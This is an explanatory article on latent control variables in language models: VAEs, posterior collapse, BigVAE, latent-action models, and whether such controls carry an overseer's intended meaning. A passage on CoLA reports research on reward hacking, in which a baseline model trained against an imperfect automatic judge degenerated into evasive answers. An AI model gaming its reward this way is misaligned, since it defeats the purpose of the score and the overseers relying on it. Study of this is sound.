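# Can a latent control variable in a language model carry the meaning an overseer intends?

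## What is a latent control, and what would it mean for it to carry intent?

A latent control is a variable inside a language model that a person or program sets to steer what the model writes. "Latent" means that the variable never appears in the text, although the wording depends on it. Researchers have built such variables hoping that each would correspond to something people recognise, such as the tone of a review or the method used in a mathematical proof.

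The overseer is the person or institution that sets the control and is responsible for what the model then does. The output may not reflect what the overseer means by a setting, because training usually determines what the variable does before people name it.

### Writing with and without a latent variable

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. A program draws one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ is the product of these steps:

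$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before position $t$. This is only the chain rule of probability, as Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, point out, and it assumes nothing about which words depend on which. Models of this kind are so good at predicting sentences that, in their view, anyone who adds a latent variable needs a very good reason.

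Fleuret (2025), in *The Free Transformer*, offers one. Take a model that writes film reviews, some favourable and some hostile. An ordinary model can learn to write both sorts, but at no point does it settle which sort it is writing. The verdict emerges from the words: once "dreary" has come up, hostile continuations become likelier. Fleuret's alternative is to draw a random yes-or-no value before the first word and let every token depend on it. Call that bit $z$, and suppose the designer wants $z = 1$ to give praise and $z = 0$ to give criticism. The model is now

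$$p(x \mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z), \qquad p(x) = \sum_{z} p(z)\, p(x \mid z)$$

$p(z)$ is the prior, the distribution of $z$ before anyone has seen a text. For the review writer, it is a fair coin flip. In practice the model also receives an input, such as the film's name, and every probability above depends on that input too.

Fleuret's toy example shows how the extra variable simplifies prediction. A hidden coin flip determines a row of symbols, each of which copies the result with a small chance of error, say 10 per cent. Given the coin, the next symbol matches it with probability 0.9, whatever came before. Without the coin, the model has to infer it from the earlier symbols. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 starts at 0.5, rises to 0.82 after a single 1, and reaches about 0.89 after two. A long text requires many such inferences, and an early error can lead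 to more errors later.

Fleuret's model draws its latent values at random when it generates. An overseer who fixes the value by hand has a latent control.

### How training gives the variable a role

The training data contain reviews but no values of $z$. The standard solution is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues adapted it to sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). A VAE has two networks. The encoder reads a finished review $x$ and outputs $q(z \mid x)$, an estimate of the posterior, which is the distribution of $z$ given the review. The decoder is the language model $p(x \mid z)$.

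In one step of training, the encoder reads a review from the data and gives, say, a probability of 0.9 to $z = 1$. A program draws a value of $z$ from that distribution. The decoder then predicts each token of the real review from the tokens before it and from $z$. Finally the training procedure adjusts both networks a little so as to raise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

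The first term measures reconstruction: how probable the decoder makes the actual review, on average, when $z$ comes from the encoder. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \sum_{z} q(z \mid x) \log \frac{q(z \mid x)}{p(z)}$$

For the review writer, the KL divergence is one bit if the encoder is certain of the value, about 0.53 bits if it is 90 per cent sure, and zero if it rates both values equally likely. The KL term in effect penalises the encoder for the information it passes to the decoder about this particular review.

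A latent variable with more capacity needs that penalty. Without it, the encoder could copy the whole text into $z$, and the decoder would score perfectly in training but be useless without the encoder. Fleuret saw something close to this on artificial sequences. When the model could use eight bits per token without penalty, it encoded the entire sequence in its latent variable and generated incorrect sequences.

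The name "lower bound" comes from a short derivation, which Kim and colleagues set out in full. Since $p(x) = p(x, z)/p(z \mid x)$ for any $z$, one can average over the encoder's distribution and then multiply and divide by $q(z \mid x)$:

$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the ELBO in another form. The second term cannot be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds $\log p(x)$, the quantity that training would ideally maximise. If $z$ is a single bit, the bound is unnecessary because $p(x)$ is a sum of two terms. But when $z$ is a long vector of continuous numbers, the sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute, so training maximises the ELBO instead.

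After training, the overseer sets $z$ directly, without the encoder, and the decoder generates a review from it. But no term in the ELBO ties $z$ to praise. The objective rewards any use of $z$ that improves the prediction of reviews by more than it increases the KL penalty, and encoding sentiment is only one possible use.

### Two rival ways to steer

To prompt a model, the overseer writes an instruction, such as a request for a harsh review, and the model processes it as part of the text it continues. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as the user's intent put into words, which may be less precise than the intent itself.

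Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its next token, usually by adding a fixed steering vector while the model runs. The model's weights stay frozen. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes early work of this kind, which tried to find a vector that would make an existing model produce a chosen sentence exactly.

The border between latent controls and activations is not sharp. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found that one of its 4,096 hidden units tracked sentiment. When they held that unit at +1, the network wrote praise, and at −1 it wrote complaints. This network is very nearly the one-bit review writer, except that nobody had designed the unit as a control. The control was also imperfect, since the complaints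 sometimes contained favourable sentences, and one opened by calling the product a great little item.

### Five conditions for carrying a meaning

Did that unit carry the meaning "negative review"? The answer depends on what one requires. It is reasonable to require five things of a latent control:

1. The output depends on $z$.
2. One setting of $z$ means the same on different inputs, a property known as cross-input consistency.
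3. That meaning is the concept the overseer has in mind.
4. Moving the control changes little else.
5. All this holds on inputs unlike the training data.

These can fail separately, and the review writer shows how.

Suppose the decoder ignores the bit and writes praise half the time and criticism half the time, whatever the overseer sets. The remaining conditions then hold only trivially, because the effect of setting $z = 1$ is zero for every film and changing the bit disturbs nothing. The control would therefore pass a test that checked only for side effects. This failure is common. In most of their training runs, Bowman and colleagues got an encoder whose output equalled the prior for every sentence, which researchers call posterior collapse.

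Now suppose the bit's effect depends on the film. With $z = 1$ the model praises comedies and pans horror films, and with $z = 0$ it does the reverse. On any single film, the bit changes only the verdict, which is the overseer's concept. This pattern may even extend to films outside the training data. But an overseer who sets $z = 1$ for a whole catalogue gets a mix of praise and criticism. A tester who averaged over equal numbers of comedies and horror films would find the same share of praise at both settings, and might wrongly conclude that the bit did nothing.

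Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, draw this distinction for a more ambitious control, $z$, which is meant to select the strategy a model uses to solve a problem, such as proof by induction or by contradiction. They require both that changing $z$ changes the strategy on a fixed problem and that a given value of $z$ selects the same strategy across related problems. If only the first holds, $z$ is just an index into the possible answers to one question.

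A bit can also have a consistent effect that isn't the intended one. Suppose $z$ is meant to control sentiment, but $z = 1$ yields long reviews and $z = 0$ short ones, on every film, old or new, with no effect on anything else. The bit controls length reliably but doesn't control sentiment at all. This may be hard to catch, because if angry customers in the training data happen to write more, a quick look at a few samples will seem to confirm that the bit has something to do with anger.

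There is good evidence that language VAEs tend to learn features of this sort. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, trained VAEs on four collections of text, including Amazon and Yelp reviews, and checked at which positions in a sentence the latent variable improved prediction. The gains were concentrated in the first few words and near the end. At one setting, the loss at those positions was around 50 per cent lower than a plain language model's. They also built a comparison model whose latent variable held only the true topic or sentiment label. The ordinary VAEs reproduced the first word of a sentence two to five times as often as that model did, which suggests that they were storing opening words and sentence length. These features help to reconstruct a text but are of little use to an overseer, who can already supply the opening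 words or stop the model at a chosen length.

A latent control can also have side effects. The bit may reliably switch every film review between praise and criticism, but $z = 0$ may also make the reviews cruder or shift them to another subject. Chang and colleagues treat a text as a point in a space whose axes are measurable attributes, such as formality and length, and the user's request as a movement through that space. They divide the error into miscalibration, which lies along the requested direction and means too much or too little of what the user wanted, and side effects, which lie at right angles to that direction. A single bit can't be set slightly too high or too low, but it can still change other attributes.

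How badly a control can miss the intended meaning depends on the data. Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, assembled Yelp reviews in which 90 per cent of the restaurant reviews were positive and 90 per cent of the reviews of other businesses were negative. They trained models on these reviews to write with a given sentiment. The training data included sentiment labels, which gave the control an advantage that an unlabelled latent variable lacks. They measured how often a classifier found the requested sentiment in each model's output, and how often the category of business matched the sentiment setting, where 50 per cent would mean no link.

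| Model | Requested sentiment achieved | Category matches sentiment setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional language model | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| Partial version of Hu and Li's method | 91.1% | 89.2% |
| Full method | 96.3% | 59.8% |

In the middle row, the control became better at changing sentiment but also altered the subject more. Someone who measured only sentiment would have called this an improvement.

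*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines disentanglement as the combination of two properties, neither of which implies the other. In its example of pictures of shapes, a variable is consistent with size if holding it fixed keeps the size fixed, even when the other variables change. It is restricted to size if changing it affects only the size. These definitions assume a reliable way to measure size in the output, so an overseer who cares about tone or honesty needs a comparable measure before checking for either property.

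Finally, the bit may work on familiar material and fail elsewhere. For example, if the training data contains almost no hostile reviews of beloved classics, the control could work perfectly on ordinary films, but the model could still praise a classic when $z = 0$. *FAST* (2022) explains why this is likely with control codes, which are explicit labels that a model receives alongside its input. If the input already predicts the attribute in the training data, the model can rely on the input instead of the code, and it then does worse on rare combinations of the two. These failures matter because an overseer mostly needs a control when the context alone would produce something else.

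The evidence from the sentiment unit on this last condition is mixed. Although the network was trained only on product reviews, that one unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, even the full set of units did slightly worse than a simple classifier based on short word sequences (95.22 against 95.64 per cent). Radford and colleagues suspected that the network had learned little about hospitality or location from product reviews. Both results are about recognising sentiment in existing text, so they are only indirect evidence about whether setting the unit would still produce the right kind of review in other domains.

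## How have language models been given latent controls, and why would anyone want them?

Radford and colleagues did not design the sentiment unit they found in their review-writing network. To build a control on purpose, a designer needs a way for a value set outside the text to influence every next token. Researchers have tried several ways since 2015, first in small networks trained from scratch and later in large pretrained models that already wrote fluently without a latent variable.

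### How z gets into the decoder

Bowman and colleagues used a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. Their decoder depended on both $z$ and that summary. They also tried joining $z$ to the input at every word and noticed little difference in performance.

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, offer more places. Each token in a transformer looks back at earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The network computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position so far, all of them vectors. It compares the query with each key and averages the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best:

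$$\mathrm{attention}(q) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$K$ and $V$ stack the keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one.

*Optimus* (2020) joined a pretrained BERT encoder to a pretrained GPT-2 decoder and compared two ways of feeding $z$ to the decoder. One adds $z$ to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. The other uses $z$ to give GPT-2 an additional "memory" token to attend to. Over five passes through the training data, the decoder reconstructed sentences with clearly lower error per word using the memory token than using the embeddings. Using both was slightly better late in training and became the default.

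Tu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *ADAVAE*, write the memory scheme as an extra key and value in each attention layer:

$$K' = [K; k_z], \qquad V' = [V; v_z], \qquad k_z = v_z = f(z)$$

where $f$ is a learned linear map. Every token can now look up $z$ as though it were a word standing before the text. Their own model uses a variant that computes $k_z$ and $v_z$ separately, so that what draws a token's attention to $z$ can differ from what the token gets from it. Zhang (2026), in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, tried several routes into a small Qwen model and generally got the best results by adding the latent vector to the queries.

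How the encoder produces $z$ can also matter a great deal. Tu and colleagues used an attention step they call latent attention. When they replaced it with the simpler method from *Optimus*, a measure of how much $z$ revealed about a Yelp review fell from 7.55 to 3.32, and the model became much worse at predicting text.

A codebook restricts $z$ to a finite list of learned vectors. The encoder picks an entry, and the decoder receives that entry's vector by one of the routes above. If the codebook has, say, 128 entries, a person could try every one, which is impossible with a vector of 768 continuous numbers.

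A route into the decoder lets a latent variable influence the output but doesn't guarantee that it will. A decoder with an extra key and value can learn to give them almost no attention weight.

### From smooth sentences to sentiment on request

Researchers initially hoped for a space of sentences in which nearby points have similar meanings. Bowman and colleagues first tested an ordinary autoencoder, which has an encoder and decoder but no KL penalty. They encoded a sentence about buying groceries and another about horses being the writer's favourite animal, then decoded points on the line between the two codes. One point produced "horses are to buy any groceries". The autoencoder had learned isolated codes for its training sentences, and the points between them had no particular meaning.

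A VAE encodes each sentence as a small cloud of points rather than a single point. The KL penalty pushes the clouds to fill the space, so the decoder has to produce plausible sentences even from points between the encoded ones. Bowman and colleagues got smoother transitions between sentences this way, but on a standard test their VAE predicted text slightly worse than the same kind of network without a latent variable.

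CTRL, a 2019 language model that Altabaa and Lafferty cite among earlier work, learned to continue text after a control code that names the kind of text. The codes come from labels that the designers can read in the training data, so the meaning of each is known in advance, but nobody can ask for a property that the labels leave out. Latent variables were appealing because they might control those unlabeled properties too.

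AdaVAE, a model by Tu and colleagues, reduced the number of parameters this approach has to train. Its encoder and decoder are both GPT-2 models whose original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only small added modules, equivalent to about 15 per cent of the parameters. To test control, Tu and colleagues trained the VAE on short Yelp reviews without sentiment labels. They then used labels to train a second, smaller generator, which takes "positive" or "negative" and produces a suitable $z$. A classifier judged whether the decoded reviews had the requested sentiment.

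When the whole decoder was trainable, 93.1 per cent did. *Optimus*, which also used a label-driven generator, reached 99.8 per cent. AdaVAE's reviews shared more word sequences with real ones but were more repetitive.

This does test whether a request gets through, and most of the later systems lack such a test. But it tests the labelled generator as much as the latent space, because a person who asks for "negative" doesn't set any coordinate of $z$ directly. The classifier also checked only sentiment. The published examples include "i've never been to this restaurant" as a negative review and "i'm always happy" as a positive one, though the second isn't obviously a review.

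Tu and colleagues also did arithmetic on latent codes. They took three sentences, A, B and C, computed $z_D = z_B - z_A + z_C$, and decoded the result, hoping to apply the change from A to B to sentence C. When C complained about quality and service and B praised the food, the output called the food "absolutely horrible". It took its subject from B and its mood from C, as intended. But they showed only a few chosen examples and did not report how often the arithmetic fails.

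### Why a prompt may not be enough

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text, and it has no separate channel for instructions. To steer it, a user has to write text that could plausibly belong in the document and that makes the desired continuation likely. A participant in a 2023 online discussion of BigVAE, a latent-variable model built on Mistral 7B, explained why this is hard.

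Someone using a language model to simulate a therapist can show that a session is the first by having the therapist ask for the client's name, but that fixes how the conversation opens. To make a friendly chat end in a quarrel, they can present it as a log that somebody posted online to complain about the argument, but this implies that at least one participant would post such a thing. A table of contents steers the text after it very well, but only in the kinds of text that have one. Generating a letter in the style of a philosopher of the 1800s is harder still, because the user has to write convincingly in that style, which they may be able to read but not produce. If they write it clumsily, the model continues in the same clumsy style.

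Instruction-tuned chat models avoid much of this. They are trained to act as an assistant that carries out requests, so a request no longer has to read as part of a story. The participant accepted this but found explicit instructions too rigid for controlling where a text goes. One could also train a model on texts preceded by summaries, but the steering would then work only for the kinds of summary in the training data.

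A latent vector sits outside the document, so it doesn't have to read like text. It also allows operations that don't work on prompts. The average of a hundred latent vectors is a single vector of the same size, whereas averaging the tokens of a hundred prompts gives gibberish, and joining the prompts end to end gives a very long one. A writer who can't describe their own style can encode passages of their prose and average the resulting vectors. A person who wants a story to end in a certain way can gradually phase in the vector for such an ending, without choosing the last sentence beforehand.

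Latent controls appeal to an overseer because many qualities people want in a text, such as tact or seriousness, are easier to show than to define, and a number, unlike an adverb, can be increased gradually. This argument is strongest for base models, but most people use chat models. It also assumes that the average of two codes decodes to a text that blends their meanings, which was not true of BigVAE at first.

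### BigVAE

BigVAE follows AdaVAE's design at a larger scale. Its developer froze the weights of Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, and trained two low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a frozen model. One adapter turns Mistral into an encoder that compresses a span of exactly 64 tokens into one vector $z$ of 768 numbers. In the encoder, each token attends to the tokens both before and after it. The other adapter turns Mistral into the decoder.

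Training had two phases. In the first, the decoder learned to reconstruct the 64 tokens from $z$. In the second, the developer froze the encoder, reinitialized the decoder's adapter and gave the decoder the preceding text as context. The decoder then learned to predict both the 64 tokens that $z$ encodes and the 64 that follow them. The vector thus came to indicate where the text is going as well as what the span contained. To write a longer text, a program encodes the latest span, has the decoder produce the next one, and repeats.

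The developer used latent attention to prevent posterior collapse and reported that it mostly or completely solved the problem. But with a weight of 0.01 on the KL term, averaging and interpolating codes didn't work until the developer raised the weight to 0.1. Bowman and colleagues' grocery sentences suggest why. When KL divergence is barely penalized, the encoder can give each span its own tiny region, and the average of two codes falls outside the regions the decoder was trained on.

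Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so their mean is shorter than they are. For example, four unrelated vectors of length 25, roughly the scale that BigVAE's code uses, have a mean of length about 12.5. The decoder was not trained on vectors this short, so the program also stretches the mean back to the usual length.

Plain sampling from BigVAE was mediocre, by the developer's own account. The results improved with guidance, which mixes a chosen vector $g$ into the code of each new span:

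$$\tilde{z}_k = (1 - w_k)\, z_k + w_k\, g$$

where $z_k$ is the code of span $k$ and $w_k$ says how strongly to pull. The developer used this in three ways. With $g$ set to an average of passages from the developer's own writing, the model reliably produced paragraphs of prose. With $g$ set to the code of a paragraph's first span, later spans kept to its topic. And with $g$ set to the code of a desired ending, and $w_k$ rising from span to span, the text moved towards that ending.

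Here, at least, a person chose the setting and checked whether the text matched it. But no one measured this, and the only evidence is a handful of examples and the discussion that followed them.

One reader said that the examples weren't very compelling, and the developer replied with a fresh one. The context was a little girl walking her dog on a bright, clear day. The latent came from a passage in the first person about a sudden downpour that soaks the narrator, who enjoys it. The developer drew four continuations:

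- In the first, the girl admires flowers and the dog keeps walking away. There is no rain.
- In the second, she finds a spring because she likes the feeling of getting wet.
- In the third, torrential rain soaks the streets and the dog, and the girl dances in it.
- In the fourth, a blinding sun torments her until she goes home.

The reader called the third continuation good and the second okay, and thought little of the other two. The developer made the fair point that the third had carried an idea from a first-person passage into a third-person story. The encoded passage also contains the words "every part of my clothes", and all four continuations repeat "every part of", applying it to the turf, the girl's walks, the ground and, in the last, "her parts". The wording carried over every time but the rain only once, as Bosc and Vincent's results on smaller VAEs would suggest.

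Another user tried BigVAE for a separate project and reported that the encoded vectors neither steered the text very well nor reconstructed it. They suspected that the published results were cherry-picked, but allowed that they might be using the code incorrectly. The developer had already conceded that the technique doesn't give full control, and argued that people should treat its performance as a lower bound because far less effort had gone into text VAEs than into ordinary language models.

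These anecdotes are weak evidence. Even if the four samples were a fair draw, one success in four gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 81 per cent for the true success rate. The test used one latent, one context and one judge, and it included no samples without the latent to show how often rain would have appeared anyway. The failed attempt is also weak evidence, because nobody established what the user had done. The anecdotes do show that a sentence's code can sometimes carry an event into a new setting, but that it doesn't do so reliably.

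### A conditional VAE on Llama 3

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Variable Modeling for Controllable and Diverse Generation From Large Language Models*, built a conditional VAE on Llama3-8B. The encoder, decoder and prior all also depend on an input, such as the previous turn of a conversation, so $z$ only has to account for what the input doesn't determine. For example, several replies may suit the same remark, and $z$ should select among them.

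To strengthen the latent's influence on the text without lowering the text's quality, Zhang and colleagues modified the usual training objective and added what they call a gradient-only skip connection. A skip connection is a shortcut past some of a network's layers. A gradient-only one carries the training signal backwards but contributes nothing when the network computes its output.

They tested the model on news articles, Yelp reviews and everyday dialogue. Their headline results for dialogue are a BERTScore of 88.30, which measures how close generated replies are in meaning to human-written reference replies, and a score of 5.49 on FED, an automatic rating of conversation quality. They report both as the best results on that dataset. A high BERTScore is evidence that the replies resemble good replies, but an overseer can't use it to judge whether a setting chosen for a gentle answer produces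 one, because no one has to choose a setting to obtain the score.

In *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) aimed to tailor control to individual users. They also extended a language model into a VAE, with a latent encoder and an adapter, and used the latent to represent a particular user's preferences. A model of the user therefore determines the setting, rather than the user choosing it directly.

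### Latent variables that a program sets

In several recent systems, no person is meant to set $z$. *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the clearest case. Each decoder layer in these models has its own set of latent vectors and a separate attention step, in which tokens supply the queries and the latent vectors supply the keys and values. Kong and colleagues also tried sharing a single set across all layers, which did worse.

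Instead of using an encoder, the training program starts with a rough distribution over $z$ for each text and improves it by 16 or more steps of gradient ascent on the ELBO for that text alone. Then it makes one small adjustment to the decoder, which all texts share. Kong and colleagues also trained an ordinary VAE with the same decoder, and its latent variable collapsed.

The models predict text very well for their size. The largest, with 76 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 3.05 on held-out web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. GPT-2 Large, with ten times the parameters, scored 11.5. The comparison needs care because the program fits $z$ to the same text it then scores, although the KL term penalizes the information $z$ gains. In a test of how closely continuations of web text resembled human ones, the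 76-million-parameter model scored 0.974, against 0.955 for GPT-2 Medium.

The program infers $z$ from the prompt when it continues one, and draws $z$ at random when it writes freely. Kong and colleagues did not measure how people would choose $z$ or what effect their choice would have. In a 12-layer model, the vectors of the first eight layers were enough to reconstruct about 65 per cent of a text, and those of the first ten more than 95 per cent. The decoder clearly uses these latents, but someone setting them by hand would be specifying something close to the wording. Kong and colleagues leave more interpretable latents to future work.

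Options-based models make the variable much smaller and set it much more often. In *OLLM*, Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2026), in *OLLM*, give the model ten options at every token. Let $h_t$ be the vector from which an ordinary model computes its prediction at step $t$. The new model adds a correction that depends on the chosen option:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + D(z_t, h_t), \qquad z_t \in \{1, \dots, 10\}$$

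During training, an encoder picks an option based on the actual next token, so different options can specialise in different continuations, which then don't have to compete for probability within one distribution. When the model generates text, a small policy network picks the option instead. This network is trained to imitate the encoder's choices without access to the next token.

Sharma and colleagues added this to a frozen model of 1.7 billion parameters, trained it on mathematical reasoning and tested it on competition problems. Conventional fine-tuning got 51 per cent of final answers right, while the options model reached about 70 per cent "under optimal latent selection". That result depends largely on optimal selection, which requires knowing which option leads to the right token. With ten candidates at each step instead of one, some gain is almost inevitable. The result shows that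 the options include good continuations, but it doesn't show that a policy, let alone a person, can find them. Sharma and colleagues left training the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs, for later.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*, had already taken that step with a similar design. They borrowed the idea from robotics, where researchers often have videos of a task but no record of the commands that the robot received. A network that compares one frame with the next can guess what action came between them. Jia and colleagues treated text in the same way:

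1. An "inverse dynamics" network reads the text up to and including the next token, and assigns the step a latent action from a codebook. A modified Llama-3.1-8B learns to predict the token from the earlier text and that action.
2. A policy network learns to guess the action from the earlier text alone, since the next token doesn't exist yet when the model is writing.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards higher reward, while the network that turns actions into words stays fixed.

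CoLA always writes the most likely token given the latent action, so any variety in its text comes from the choice of actions. To measure this variety, Jia and colleagues generated several continuations of the same text and computed how similar their embeddings were. Choosing actions at random produced more diverse continuations than ordinary sampling from Llama. This shows that the actions affect the output, though low similarity could reflect drift rather than useful variety.

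On a set of 500 mathematics problems, CoLA scored 42.4 after reinforcement learning, and the Llama baseline 38.2. A search over latent actions raised CoLA to 68.2, but search also brought the baseline to about 63, so most of that jump came from searching. The gains were larger on two simulated environments in which a model carries out household tasks (ALFWorld) or science tasks (ScienceWorld):

| After reinforcement learning | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new tasks | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks |
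|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama baseline | 68.6 | 71.6 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| CoLA | 77.9 | 74.6 | 28.4 | 21.8 |

The result most relevant to oversight concerns reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Jia and colleagues trained both CoLA and the baseline to score well with an imperfect automatic judge, and removed the usual penalty for diverging from the original model. The baseline's answers degenerated. When asked to find the longest river in Africa, it replied that "as a researcher" it would like to clarify what the question meant, while CoLA named the Nile. CoLA's policy could only choose among latent actions that the fixed network had already learned to turn into sensible text, so the flawed reward did less harm to its answers. This is a good reason to want a latent action space even if nobody ever learns what the actions mean.

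When Jia and colleagues write of better controllability, they mean that an optimiser can find higher rewards. This benefit is different from control by a person. CoLA's policy picks a new action for every token, hundreds of times in one answer, and no single action stands for "be brief" or "argue by contradiction".

Li, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, extended the method to models that discuss images. Their codebook has 128 entries, compared with about 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For a typical 200-token reply, this cuts the number of possible sequences of choices from around $10^{1036}$ to $10^{421}$, which is still vast but much easier to explore. Averaged over all their tests, reinforcement learning on latent actions scored 4 per cent higher than on tokens, as judged by another language model. It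 also produced more varied replies during training. Li and colleagues didn't test whether a person could use the 128 actions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which concepts the actions capture or how these relate to behaviour people would recognise.

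## Why does a model ignore its latent variable, and can this be prevented?

Many latent variables have no effect on the text, whereas a latent action can change it even when nobody can interpret that action. This failure, called posterior collapse, spoiled most of Bowman and colleagues' training runs in 2015. Ten years later, it also occurred in the ordinary VAE that Kong and colleagues trained for comparison. It happens partly because a good enough language model gains nothing under the training objective, the ELBO, by using $z$.

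### Why using z brings no gain

He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, study collapse by averaging the ELBO's KL term over the training data, which splits it into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I_q(x; z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

$I_q(x; z)$ is the mutual information, the average amount of information $z$ carries about the text. $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole data set, so the last term measures how far this distribution is from the prior.

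Let $H(x)$ be the entropy of the data, which is the lowest average cost at which any model can predict it. Knowing $z$ can reduce that cost by at most $I_q(x; z)$. The average ELBO therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{ELBO} \le \big[-H(x) + I_q(x;z)\big] - \big[I_q(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))\big] \le -H(x)$$

The mutual information cancels in the training objective, because $z$ can never improve the prediction term by more than it increases the KL divergence. A decoder that predicts text perfectly without $z$ therefore maximizes the objective with a KL divergence of zero.

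In the film-review example, suppose half the reviews are favourable. An ordinary model's loss includes one bit, somewhere in the review, for predicting the verdict. Giving the model a $z$ that encodes the verdict removes that bit but adds a KL penalty of one bit. If the encoder's prediction of the verdict is less certain, the saving and the penalty shrink together.

In practice, using the latent variable can add more to the KL divergence than it removes from the reconstruction loss. On a standard collection of English sentences, Bowman and colleagues' plain network had an average loss of 100 nats per sentence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Their VAE reduced the reconstruction loss to 99 but added a KL divergence of 2, for a total of 101.

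Real decoders are imperfect, so $z$ can still help. Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs*, point out that if a latent variable informs only one token, the improvement in prediction can at best equal the KL penalty. If it informs many later tokens, the penalty applies once but the variable can improve many predictions. A perfect decoder would still gain nothing, since it could infer the same information from the earlier words, but a weaker one might infer it poorly. Early image VAEs predicted each pixel independently, so they needed $z$ to coordinate the pixels. A pretrained language model is at the other extreme, because it already predicts text well without a latent variable.

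### What collapse amounts to

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that the posterior equals the prior exactly when the likelihood $p(x \mid z)$ is the same for every value of $z$. The proof needs only Bayes' rule:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{p(x)}$$

If $p(x \mid z)$ has the same value $c$ for every $z$, then $p(x)$, its average over the prior, is also $c$. The two cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving $p(z \mid x) = p(z)$. Conversely, if $p(z \mid x) = p(z)$, dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by $p(z)$ gives $p(x \mid z) = p(x)$ for every $z$ that the prior allows, and $p(x)$ doesn't depend on $z$.

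Wang and colleagues call such a latent variable non-identifiable. Their standard for identifiability is weak, because a variable only has to affect the probability of the text to meet it. The data may still not determine what the variable means.

The proof involves no neural network or encoder, so collapse can happen without either. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a classical linear model with two latent variables, computing its posterior by sampling instead of using an encoder. As they raised the noise in the model, the likelihood became flatter and the posterior moved towards the prior, until it collapsed. The theorem covers only the exact posterior, however. An encoder too simple to represent the exact posterior can output the prior even when the decoder uses $z$.

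Their most instructive example is a model with two clusters. The latent variable $z$ picks one of two Gaussian distributions with equal probability, a program draws a point from it, and a flexible function maps that point to the data. The data are 5,000 points in two well-separated clusters, so the model is exactly right for them. Yet two quite different parameter settings fit equally well:

- In setting A, each value of $z$ produces one of the clusters.
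- In setting B, the two Gaussians are identical, and the flexible function bends that one shape into both clusters. Either value of $z$ then produces the entire data set.

At a point $x$ well inside the left cluster, the left cluster's distribution has some density $a$, and the right cluster's density is practically zero.

| | $p(x \mid z=1)$ | $p(x \mid z=2)$ | $p(x)$ | $p(z=1 \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
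| Setting A | $a$ | 0 | $a/2$ | 1 |
| Setting B | $a/2$ | $a/2$ | $a/2$ | 1/2 |

Maximum likelihood depends only on the third column, which is the same in both rows. Setting B corresponds to the review writer that ignores its bit. Taken together, its reviews are as realistic as those of a writer that obeys the bit. The posterior would also collapse, even with the correct parameters, if the data had only one cluster, because the two values of $z$ would have nothing to distinguish.

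### How training arrives at the collapsed solution

When both solutions fit equally well, the course of training determines which one the model reaches. He et al. attribute the model's failure to use $z$ to an encoder that learns too slowly. At the start of training, $z$ and the text are almost unrelated. The decoder then begins to use $z$ a little, which moves the exact posterior away from the prior, and the encoder's distribution should move with it. If the encoder lags, the ELBO penalises the gap between its distribution and the exact posterior, and the decoder can close that gap by ignoring $z$.

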